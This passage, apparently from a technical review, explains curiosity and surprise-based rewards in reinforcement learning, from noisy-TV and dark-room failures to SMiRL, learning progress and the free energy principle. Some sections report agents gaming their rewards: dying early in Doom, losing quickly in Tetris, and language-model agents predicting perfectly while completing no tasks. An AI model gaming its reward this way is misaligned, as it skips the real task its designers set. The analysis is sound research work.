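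| Looks so far | Expected surprise of the next look (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.01 |

The exact figure at 100 looks is a little below the approximation because the agent's starting belief has about the same weight as 16 extra looks. Surprise stays at 4 bits throughout.

An agent that maximises information gain would first pull all eight levers, which bring 3 bits each, and then turn to the TV. It ends up in the same room as the agent that maximises surprise, but only because nothing else is left to learn. If a new lever appears 20 steps away after 100 looks, the agent leaves, because the walk and the pull take 21 steps and bring 3 bits, while 21 more looks at the TV would bring less than 2. Early on it would have stayed, because the first 21 looks bring more than 3 bits. The agent rewarded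 for prediction error in the lamp example would never leave, because its expected reward at the TV never falls below 25 per step, and 21 steps there bring far more reward than a new lever.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

Theorists have studied the ideal version of this agent while assuming as little as possible about the world. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent considers every world that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced the reward with a drive to explore, so the agent needs no teacher to supply rewards.

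One of his versions, the Shannon knowledge-seeking agent, earns −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that its mixture of hypotheses gave to what it observed. This is surprise under another name. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why it works in some worlds and fails in others. The probability ξ is a weighted sum over hypotheses,

ξ(observation) = Σ weight of hypothesis × probability the hypothesis gives the observation

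so a low ξ can come from uncertain weights or from hypotheses that themselves treat the observation as a matter of chance.

If every hypothesis is deterministic, the only uncertainty is about which one is true. An observation rules out every hypothesis that predicted something else. The weights of the remaining hypotheses must again add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1/ξ. The information gain is therefore log(1/ξ), which equals the surprise. In the workshop example, the first pull of a lever has 3 bits of surprise and gives 3 bits of information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information coincide for deterministic worlds in general.

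When hypotheses can include chance, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. If all hypotheses agree that the TV shows each picture with a probability of 1/16, no picture changes the weight of any hypothesis, yet every picture gives the Shannon agent a reward of 4 bits. In a 2013 interview with the research institute MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

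*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this problem the same year. It defined an agent, KL-KSA, that maximises expected information gain over any countable set of hypotheses, including the set of all computable worlds with chance in them. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary Bayesian agent may not learn this, because it may never gather evidence about the actions it has rejected.

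KL-KSA also avoids traps, which is relevant to the dark-room problem. Orseau pointed out in the interview that an agent whose goal was to predict its future perfectly might jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions there would be flawless. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a trap because there is nothing to learn in it.

Surprise can mislead an agent even when nothing it observes is random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action shows a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other, so the result would reveal which world the agent is in, but there is a 90% chance that the world ends before anything appears. The second action shows a 0 in both worlds, with a 50% chance that the world ends first. If the agent scores actions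 by entropy and doesn't correct for the missing probability, the first action gets 0.432 bits and the second gets 0.5, so the agent chooses the action that can't teach it anything. Rescaling the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1 removes the error.

KL-KSA is an ideal that nobody can run. The same paper shows that, in its general form, even an agent close to the optimum is only computable "in the limit", meaning that a program can keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on a good one, but can't detect when it has settled. The ideal has still influenced agents that have a task, including BayesExp, which pursues its task reward by default and switches to information-seeking for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls over time, so the agent keeps exploring, but only where it still expects to learn enough.

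### Approximating information gain with neural networks

A practical agent needs beliefs it can store and update. In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft and colleagues gave the agent a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The reward is the divergence of the new weight distribution from the old one after the agent trains on an observation. Noise from a familiar TV should hardly change these distributions. But the agent has to approximate them, and Hou and colleagues consider such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale to images, as in Atari games or robotics.

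*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia et al., 2022) moved the calculation from the weights to a compact hidden description of each transition. The agent forms a belief about this description before it sees the outcome and another afterwards, and its reward is the divergence between the two. This takes much less computation than tracking beliefs about every weight. The method withstands noise only if the hidden description leaves out which random picture appeared. Otherwise the agent's belief changes with every new picture, although it has learned nothing about how the TV works.

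A third approximation uses several ordinary models and rewards the agent where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed it in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019):

reward = variance of the models' predictions for the same situation and action

Suppose two models start with guesses of 0 and 8 for both the lever and the TV in the lamp example, and each round of training halves each guess's distance from the true average. The gap between the guesses shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2 at both places, so the variance falls from 16 to 4 to 1. At the TV, both models converge on a guess of 5. That guess is wrong every time, but the agent gets no reward for the error because the models agree.

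Disagreement between models can understate or overstate how much the agent has left to learn. Two models that start with the same prediction agree however wrong they are, so the agent has no reason to visit the lever. Models that train on different samples of noise keep disagreeing until each has trained on enough of it. The TV's variance is 25, so predictions averaged from 25 pictures still have a variance of 1 across models. The agent also has to train and run several world models instead of one.

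### Learning Progress Monitoring

The most direct comparison of these repairs comes from *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, in which Hou and colleagues propose a return to learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), avoids the fault of measuring progress on an observation the model has just trained on. It uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the error of the dynamics model's previous version would have been in the same situation. The agent updates both at regular intervals. Between updates, it earns

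reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

where the error is the mean squared error over the whole observation. Neither version of the dynamics model has trained on the new observation. At the TV, the error model learns the usual size of the error, the current model's errors scatter around the same level, and the differences average out to zero.

Taking logarithms makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls. A drop from 100 to 25 gives a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, and so does a drop from 6.25 to 1.56. In the lamp example, the lever would keep giving 1.39 per round long after the errors had become trivial. Real networks eventually stop improving, and in the test with handwritten digits, LPM's rewards for both the predictable and the random transition reached zero after about 150 steps.

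#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which suggests that more reward means more information. Their theorem establishes less than that. It shows that

reward ≥ information gain / c

for a positive constant c, that the reward is zero if the information gain is zero, and, under a further condition, that the reverse also holds. A small reward therefore guarantees that the agent has learned little. A large reward guarantees nothing, because the inequality allows the reward to be large while the gain is small. An agent that follows the largest rewards needs the guarantee in the other direction.

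The theorem also assumes that each observation is a fixed function of the situation and action plus Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. A noisy TV is far noisier than its surroundings, so this assumption excludes the uneven noise that makes the problem hard. The theorem further replaces the likelihood of the data with an expression based on the logarithm of the error, and requires the trained model to fit the data at least as well as the agent's updated beliefs do on average. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily say what happens without the Gaussian assumption, and rely on experiments instead.

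A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. It states that if the agent compared the current model with a single earlier model, instead of an expected error, the reward could be negative even when the agent had gained information. The proof requires an earlier model that fits the data better than the current one. But Hou and colleagues choose the current model to be the best fit, or close to it, so an earlier model could fit only slightly better, if at all. The averaging may well be useful for reducing random fluctuations, but that is a weaker claim than that it is necessary.

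#### What the experiments found

In the mountain-car task, LPM explored less than several other methods when the agent could not trigger noise. The table shows the average share of the 100 bins that the agents visited. EDT rewards distance in time from earlier observations, and EME uses a learned measure of the difference between successive states.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
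|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

LPM lost the smallest share of its coverage, partly because it started with less coverage. With noise, it led the ensemble by six percentage points across five runs per method, but its own runs had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. The result is better evidence that LPM is robust to noise than that it explores more than an ensemble. AMA's poor result is harder to interpret because it covered only a third of the bins even when there was no noise to subtract.

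Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. They report that LPM had the best coverage in all three versions of the maze, one without noise and two with it. But their graph shows EDT ahead in the noise-free maze, with 1,276 places. LPM averaged 1,348 places over the three versions and reached 1,434 and 1,340 in the noisy ones, which implies about 1,269 in the noise-free maze, close to EDT's result. These figures also mean that LPM covered more of the maze with noise than without it, which the theory doesn't predict and which may be due to chance.

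The Atari tests used Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, each in a normal version and one in which idle actions brought up a random photograph. LPM had the highest game score in four of the six versions. The photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made no real difference in Ms. Pac-Man. EME was the strongest method in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero when the photographs were added.

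In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many. LPM's reward faded until the agent entered a new part of the temple, then rose sharply, as a measure of learning should. In a small grid world with lava, where too much curiosity kills the agent, ICM did about as well as LPM. Neither test had added noise, so they show that the repair doesn't ruin exploration in environments without it.

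Together, these experiments and the results for Curiosity-Critic favour rewards that compare an error with an expected error over rewards that use the error alone. They don't yet show which method is best. Hou and colleagues tested their method against an ensemble but not a critic, Bhaskara and Wang did the reverse, and each group chose the noise used to test its own method.

### What people do

Hou and colleagues took their idea from research on human curiosity. Ten and colleagues, in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021), let people choose among four learning activities of different difficulty, one of which was random and impossible to learn. A model of people's choices performed best when it included both their recent accuracy and their recent improvement. People seem to track their learning progress, but they also respond to how well they are doing,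 which on its own would favour tasks they have already mastered.

In a later experiment, people behaved much more like an agent in front of a noisy TV. Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Novelty as a Drive of Human Exploration in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2025), had people search for rewards in an environment they explored one choice at a time. One part of it was highly random and contained no reward. An agent that maximised information gain would have stopped going back to the random part, but people kept returning to it, and more so when they had reason to expect that they could still find better rewards.

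Novelty fitted people's choices best among the explanations the researchers compared, ahead of surprise and information gain. A region with many random outcomes keeps producing situations that a person has rarely seen, and an agent that counts its visits has the same weakness when it watches static. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they gave people different tasks. Ten and colleagues offered activities that people could practise with feedback, so progress was easy to notice. People looking for a hidden reward had no such feedback, and the reward might still be in a place they had rarely seen.

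## Reinforcement learning agents that minimise surprise

In the three-room world, the agent that minimised surprise chose the dark room and never left. Yet an agent of this kind has learned to play Tetris without any reward from the game. It succeeded because a Tetris board keeps changing whatever the player does, so the agent could not find an unchanging state like the dark room and stay there.

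### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, took the free energy principle as inspiration and turned it into an ordinary reward. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. In each episode, such as one game, the agent builds up a density, a model of how likely each state is, from the states it has seen since the episode began. At every step:

1. The agent acts and observes the next state.
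2. It receives the reward log p(next state), where p comes from the density as it stood before this observation.
3. It adds the new state to its record and refits the density.
4. It passes the density's parameters and the number of steps so far to its policy, along with the state itself.

The reward is surprise with the sign reversed, so familiar states score higher than unfamiliar ones. In Tetris, the agent estimates the probability of a board from how often each square has held a block, treating the squares as independent. If a square was empty on nine of the last ten boards, leaving it empty contributes −0.15 bits to the reward and putting a block there contributes −3.32 bits.

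The fourth step is needed because the other three make the reward depend on what the agent has already seen. Suppose two agents have each spent ten steps in the dark room, and one has seen the symbol D nine times and the other only once. If both stay, the next D gives the first agent a reward of −0.15 bits and the second −3.32. A learning algorithm given only the room as its state could not explain this difference. Once the state also includes the density's parameters and the step count, the reward is a fixed function of the state, so standard reinforcement learning applies. The policy can also take into account how each step will change the density and therefore later rewards.

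For images, Berseth and colleagues sometimes fit the density to the output of a network that learns to compress them. This network keeps training from one episode to the next, and its weights aren't part of the policy's input, so the reward is no longer a fixed function of that input. Even so, the agents learned faster with this network in several tasks.

### Unpredictable and varied

The agent in the three-room example predicted each observation from its action. SMiRL instead measures surprise with a density that records only how often each state occurs, regardless of the action. Its average surprise is at least the entropy of the states the agent visits, and equals that entropy when the density is accurate. SMiRL therefore avoids variety even when the variety is entirely predictable.

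The difference appears once the agent knows what all the levers do. Suppose the levers show eight different symbols, and the agent keeps to one behaviour until the density is accurate.

| Behaviour | Surprise per step, given the action (bits) | Surprise per step, under the density of visited states (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat one known lever | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle through eight known levers | 0 | 3 |
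| Watch the TV | 4 | 4 |

An agent rewarded only for correct predictions is indifferent between the first three behaviours, but SMiRL prefers the dark room, or a single lever, to cycling through all eight. It would have the same preference even if it were told in advance what every lever does, because the 3 bits measure how varied its observations are, not how much it has left to learn.

Reversing the sign makes the agent seek variety, which doesn't protect it from noise either. The agent earns 3 bits per step by cycling through the levers, but 4 from the TV. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a three-state example in which every policy that maximises the entropy of visited states takes the agent to a random, uninformative state and keeps it there.

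### Static and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues distinguish static environments, in which little happens unless the agent acts in a coordinated way, from unstable ones, in which disruptive events happen anyway. SMiRL can achieve low entropy in a static environment by doing nothing, but in an unstable one it has to act to keep its observations familiar. A novelty-seeking agent can instead find novelty in an unstable environment by watching the world change, without learning to do anything.

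Their example of an unstable environment is a robot outdoors in changing weather. The robot can build a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but more predictable later. We can use invented numbers to check when building the shelter lowers total surprise. Suppose the weather produces 2 bits of surprise per step, so 100 steps outside produce 200 bits. Building the shelter takes ten steps at 6 bits each, and afterwards the robot always sees the same interior. If the density gives the interior a probability of k/(10 + k) on its kth appearance, the remaining 90 steps add about 44 bits, most of them early on. The total with the shelter is then about 104 bits, roughly half the total for staying outside. Over only 20 steps, staying outside would produce less surprise than building the shelter.

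In Tetris, SMiRL eventually stopped losing, matching an agent that was penalised for losing. Two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, made new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse during training. SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the game Doom. With SMiRL, a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to keep its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it, whereas the novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

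The haunted house tests whether an agent will accept more surprise early in an episode to reach a less surprising state later. Enemies pursue the agent through a maze, and a safe room on the far side keeps them out, but the doors on the way are in different places in every episode. The trained agent searches for the doors, which raises its surprise early on, and then has much lower surprise in the safe room. It learned to reach the room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited places to the SMiRL reward. The two rewards are compatible because the bonus counts visits over the whole of training, while SMiRL's density starts afresh in each episode. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on a moving treadmill, but made no difference at the cliff or on the pedestal.

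#### Ending the game early

The successes in Tetris and Doom required changes to the games. In Doom, the agent learned to die as soon as possible because a new game returned it to a familiar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues made it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the reward is never above zero, so the agent could score well by quickly piling pieces into a single tower and losing. The researchers made losing clear the board without ending the episode or resetting the density estimate. The agent then had to keep the board familiar for a fixed number of steps, and clearing rows was a good way to do that.

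The environment must therefore be both unstable and hard to escape. In these two games, the agent had an easy escape until the researchers removed it.

#### Measuring instability

Berseth and colleagues propose a test for whether an environment suits SMiRL. They train RND and SMiRL, estimate the entropy of the states each one visits, and subtract from each estimate the entropy of the states a random agent visits. The sum of the two differences is the entropy gap. If it is strongly negative, an agent can reduce entropy far more than it can raise it, and the environment is considered unstable.

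| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | 1.2 | −7.3 | −6.1 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The *TakeCover* row uses 1.2 and a gap of −6.1, which follow from the entropies in the paper's appendix. The published table has −1.2 and −8.5 because of a sign error.

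The last five environments are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues say that most Atari games lack a clear negative gap, and they expect SMiRL to do poorly in most of them. The gap depends on the agents as well as the environment. In a ninth environment, the Atari game River Raid, SMiRL ended with more entropy than random play, although it was trained to reduce entropy. A designer has to train both agents to calculate the gap, and once they are trained, it would be simpler to observe their behaviour directly.

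#### Penalising unusual states

Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimising surprise might also limit the damage from a badly specified task reward. An agent that exploits a mistake in its reward will often do something strange, so a penalty for unusual states could discourage it. They did not test this. But unwanted behaviour can be familiar, as dying quickly was in their Doom experiments. An exploit can also become familiar within an episode if the agent keeps repeating it.

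The idea is more plausible if the density starts with examples of good behaviour, because "unusual" then means unlike those examples. Berseth and colleagues tried this for another purpose. When they put a picture of a desired Tetris board into the density, the agent arranged blocks to resemble it, and when they used eight recorded walks, a humanoid with a task reward learned to walk faster and fell less often. But much of the information about what the designer wants then comes from the examples, because the surprise-minimising reward alone does not provide it.

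### The two objectives side by side

Most experiments test one kind of agent, usually in an environment that suits it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) compared two agents that differed only in the sign of the reward. One received log p of the next state, as in SMiRL, and the other received −log p. Each agent ran five times in each environment.

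In a static maze, the surprise minimiser learned to stand still. The maximiser explored and consistently found the exit, although neither agent received a reward for finding it. The result reversed in a field of randomly moving butterflies, where the minimiser hunted the butterflies and the maximiser avoided them, because a butterfly keeps changing the picture until the agent catches it. In Tetris, the minimiser survived more reliably than an agent trained on the game's own reward.

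The minimiser failed most clearly on the image-based version of Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. It scored zero, while the maximiser did reasonably well. An agent that stays at the side of the road earns no points, but it sees less variety there than it would while crossing.

Language-model agents have since shown a dark-room failure too. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a small extra reward when they predicted their next observation better than the one before. In text-based household tasks, the agents learned to predict perfectly but completed no tasks. The training method compared several attempts at a task and rescaled the differences in reward between them. When every attempt failed, most of the remaining difference came from the prediction reward, and the rescaling made it large, however small it had been. Without the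 rescaling, the agents completed 51.6% of tasks, against 49.5% for agents with no prediction reward. Wang is a single independent researcher, so the result still needs replication.

### Letting the agent choose its objective

Hugessen and colleagues proposed an agent that chooses between the two objectives by itself. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before each episode, the agent decides whether to maximise or minimise surprise. It receives that reward throughout the episode, and the policy sees which objective is in force. Afterwards, the bandit gets the feedback

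feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

where H(agent) is the entropy of the states visited in the episode and H(random) is the entropy for a randomly acting agent. The bandit then favours the objective with the higher average feedback, plus a bonus for the one it has tried less. The reasoning is that a random agent can't control its environment, so an agent that moves entropy far from the random level must be exerting control.

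Under this rule, the agent maximised entropy in the maze and minimised it in Tetris and a large butterfly field, and it did well in all three. In a simplified version of Freeway, it also scored close to agents trained on the task reward. But in simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the task reward and a random agent had similar entropy. Controlling entropy had little to do with playing those games well, so choosing whether to maximise or minimise it could not help much.

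The bandit itself failed because it chose whichever objective took the agent further from random behaviour, even though the task stayed the same. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large field with many butterflies, even a random agent caught a lot of them. A minimiser therefore differed little from a random agent, while a maximiser, which avoided butterflies, differed more. The bandit chose to maximise, and the agent caught few. With very few butterflies, a random agent missed most of them, so the bandit chose to minimise and the agent caught nearly all. At medium and low densities, the bandit switched between the two objectives.

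The three-room world shows that the bandit can also produce either of the two original failures. Suppose a random agent enters a random room at each step and pulls a random known lever in the workshop. The entropy of its observations is 3.35 bits. The minimiser lowers this to 0 in the dark room, a change of 100%, while the maximiser raises it to 4 at the TV, a change of 20%, so the bandit picks the dark room. With nine dark rooms instead of one, the random agent's entropy would be only 1.33 bits, the maximiser would change it by 201%, and the bandit would pick the TV. The agent learns nothing from either choice, because the feedback measures control over entropy rather than learning.

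### Using both objectives in one episode

A method that rewards an agent for both minimising and maximising surprise has to keep the two rewards separate. If it adds a · log p for minimising surprise to −b · log p for maximising it, the total is (a − b) · log p, which is one of the two original rewards with a different weight.

#### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, separate the objectives by giving the agent two policies that take turns. The Control policy minimises its own surprise. The Explore policy acts first, and its reward is the surprise Control experiences afterwards. Explore therefore earns nothing just for watching static. It has to leave the agent somewhere Control can't quickly make predictable. If there is a dark room near the TV, Control moves the agent there, and Explore gains little from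 having stopped at the TV.

Fickinger and colleagues prove a result about this game for environments in which the agent sees only noisy observations of hidden states, and no two states share an observation. In such an environment,

entropy of observations = average noise within a state + entropy of states visited

An agent can maximise the left-hand side by choosing noisy states. If it can divide its time freely, the share it spends in a state is proportional to that state's weight, eʰ, where h is the state's noise in nats. A TV with 16 equally likely pictures has h = ln 16, so its weight is 16, while a room that always looks the same has a weight of 1. With nine such rooms and one TV, the agent spends 16/25, or 64%, of its time at the TV. If the TV shows the 10-by-10 screen of static from earlier, its weight is 2¹⁰⁰ and the agent almost never leaves.

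Control can remove the noise term by going to a dark room, so Explore can then compete only over the number of different states. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent can reach a dark room from every state in a fixed number of steps. If the TV were far from any dark room, Explore could still gain reward from it. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent comes within that number of steps of every state, not that it visits them all.

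In a grid world with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the combined agent visited every room during training. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms, and the lights distracted RND. The combined agent's two policies, Control and Explore, also pushed each other towards more elaborate behaviour. Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to return to the flashing lights, and Control responded by locking the door between them.

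The combined agent had the highest score in three of four Atari games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, apparently because it avoided being hit by cars. This contradicts the score of zero that Hugessen and colleagues later reported for a surprise minimiser in the same game. The two groups used different learning algorithms and their own implementations, and neither group explains the difference, so Freeway is weak evidence for either view of surprise minimisation. SMiRL did poorly in Space Invaders, despite a negative entropy gap there, because it hid from the enemies.

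The designer still has to tune the method. Fickinger and colleagues let the two policies take turns of different lengths, which changes the balance between exploration and control. They also ignore surprise during the first half of Control's turn, so that Control can take surprising actions at first if they reduce surprise later.

#### Two sets of skills

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use one network instead of two policies. The network receives the state and a list of random numbers that determines the agent's behaviour, or skill. Positive numbers select skills that maximise surprise, and negative numbers select skills that minimise it. The agent spends the first half of each episode maximising surprise and the second half minimising it.

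They tested whether training with the mixture prepares agents for later tasks. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one, on 12 tasks for simulated robots. The mixture's overall score was 6% higher than that of an otherwise identical method that only maximised surprise. Almost all of the gain came from the four-legged robot, which scored 635 instead of 460 at walking and 911 instead of 717 at standing. The two methods mostly had similar scores on a two-legged walker and a robot arm.

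These robots operate in deterministic worlds where nothing happens by itself, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the mixture copes with instability. Two further experiments tested this. With random disturbances added to the walker's actions, the mixture performed almost as well as before, while the method that only maximised surprise got worse. In two Doom scenarios, the mixture scored 510 and 63,497, compared with 462 and 51,793 for a version that only minimised surprise.

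Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their agent switches objectives halfway through the episode regardless of what is happening. To show why an agent needs both objectives, they give the example of a household robot that usually does chores but might have to put out a fire. On a fixed schedule, the robot would minimise surprise during the fire only if the fire broke out in the second half of the episode.

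### One reward for both environments

Switching objectives also makes learning harder, because the same action can earn a positive reward in one episode and a negative one in the next. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object to this and propose a single reward, built on information gain:

reward = information gain − λ · noise

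The noise is the aleatoric uncertainty about the next state, and λ sets how much to penalise it. In the three-room world, the agent earns 3 bits for the first pull of an unknown lever, 0 for pulling a known lever or staying in the dark room, and −4λ for watching a TV with known odds. It would avoid the TV and learn all eight levers, after which it would be indifferent between the levers and the dark room.

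Furutanpey and Dustdar tested their method, PRIME, on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 runs per method. The maze column gives each method's best average over 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
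| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL's failure in the maze matches the result from Hugessen and colleagues. PRIME did well in both environments, but so did RND, which has no term for minimising surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that RND did well because the noise in these two environments is about the same everywhere. They left a comparison with the switching methods for later work.

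PRIME's success with the butterflies is also weak evidence that it had learned to minimise surprise. The version Furutanpey and Dustdar ran approximates information gain with a count of visits, and it treats a situation as new if the number of remaining butterflies has changed, so catching a butterfly directly earns a novelty bonus. They describe the agent in this environment as a novelty-seeker.

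In the maze, PRIME's success rate fell from its peak of 79% to 4% in the last 20 episodes, and the other agents without a task reward declined too. This decline is expected from the reward, because once the agent knows the maze, walking to the exit brings no information and standing still carries no penalty. Only a preference for the exit itself would give the agent a reason to go there.

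## The dark-room objection to the free energy principle

SMiRL minimises surprise because its designers rewarded it for doing so. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things do something similar without a designer. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, illustrates this by comparing living things with snowflakes. A snowflake melts when the air warms up, but an animal can move somewhere cooler. An animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it is normally found in them. Those conditions are probable under a model of its normal life, and deadly ones are improbable. An animal that keeps its surprise low over the long run therefore keeps itself alive.

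### Why free energy is an upper bound on surprise

An animal usually can't calculate its own surprise, −ln p(o), at an observation o. To find p(o), it would have to add up the probabilities of every state of the world that could have produced o. Free energy avoids this sum. It depends only on the animal's model and on q(s), its current beliefs about the hidden state s of the world. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the standard definition:

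F = average under q of [ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)]

Here p(s, o) is the probability that the model gives to the state and the observation together. It equals p(s | o) · p(o), where p(s | o) is what a perfect reasoner with the same model would believe after seeing o. Since p(o) is the same for every s, it can come out of the average:

F = average under q of [ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The last part is the surprise. The average before it is the divergence of the animal's beliefs from the perfect reasoner's, and it is never negative. To see why, take the ratio x = p(s | o) / q(s). Its average under q is at most 1, because the probabilities p(s | o) add up to 1. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the average of ln x is at most 0. The divergence is the average of −ln x, so it is at least 0, and therefore

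F ≥ −ln p(o)

We can check this with the drawer that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. The first toss lands heads, with a surprise of 0.42 bits.

| Belief after the toss that the coin is fair | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 50% (the old belief) | 0.50 |
| 33% (the correct new belief) | 0.42 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

An animal can lower its free energy by improving its beliefs, which is what perception does in Friston's account, but free energy can't fall below the surprise. To lower the surprise itself, the animal has to act so that it observes something else, or its model has to change through learning or evolution. *EcoNet* (2025), a paper on managing household energy with active inference, notes that machine learning uses the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it the evidence lower bound.

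### The premises

The dark-room objection has three premises:

1. Organisms act only to minimise surprise.
2. An unchanging dark room minimises surprise.
3. Organisms do not seek out such rooms and stay in them.

The three premises cannot all be true, because together they imply that organisms able to reach a dark room would both stay there and not stay there. Critics conclude that the principle is false, or that it is incomplete because something besides surprise also drives behaviour. Hardly anyone disputes that most animals avoid such rooms, so the argument is about the other two premises.

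In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) reject hunger as an explanation for why an agent that avoids surprise would eventually leave a dark room. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the person dies. A theory that allows only surprise as a motive therefore has to explain why hunger is surprising, not just why it is unpleasant or dangerous.

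### Surprise depends on the creature's model

The best-known reply appears in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a conversation between Christopher Thornton as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. They do not reach agreement, so it matters who makes which claim.

Thornton presents the objection as a dilemma. If creatures don't interpret what they sense, their probabilities can only be the frequencies of raw sensory data, and the best way to reduce surprise is to block their senses or move into the nearest dark room. If creatures can interpret what they sense in any way at all, the problem disappears, but then the claim that they reduce surprise seems true by definition.

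Friston rejects the premise that a dark room minimises surprise. He distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signals alone, H(s), from their average surprise under the creature's model m, H(s | m). Darkness lowers the first, but the principle is about the second. His example is a football fan who arrives at an empty stadium. Hardly anything changes there, yet the fan is surprised because the fan's model predicted a match.

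Two invented creatures, one living on the surface and one in a cave, illustrate the difference. At every step, each observes food, light, movement or darkness. The surface creature's model assigns probability 1/2 to food, 1/4 to light, 15/64 to movement and 1/64 to darkness. The cave creature's model assigns 1/2 to darkness, 1/4 to food, 15/64 to movement and 1/64 to light.

| Observation | Surprise for the surface creature (bits) | Surprise for the cave creature (bits) |
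|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Food | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Light | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Movement | 2.09 | 2.09 |

The surface creature's observations in the dark room have an entropy of 0, but each one carries 6 bits of surprise. The creature would therefore leave, as Friston argues.

However, the surface creature might still not live a normal life. Its surprise would average 1.58 bits per step if it divided its time in the proportions its model expects, but only 1 bit if it stayed beside the food and observed nothing else. When a model scores each step separately, the least surprising life always consists of repeating the most probable observation, so the dark-room problem recurs with food in place of darkness. Friston's reply avoids this because he requires models of a changing world to include movement from one sensory state to another. Such a model could make more food improbable after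 a long meal. The creature's expectations then have to describe its whole way of life, of which an aversion to darkness is only a small part.

### A creature that expects the dark

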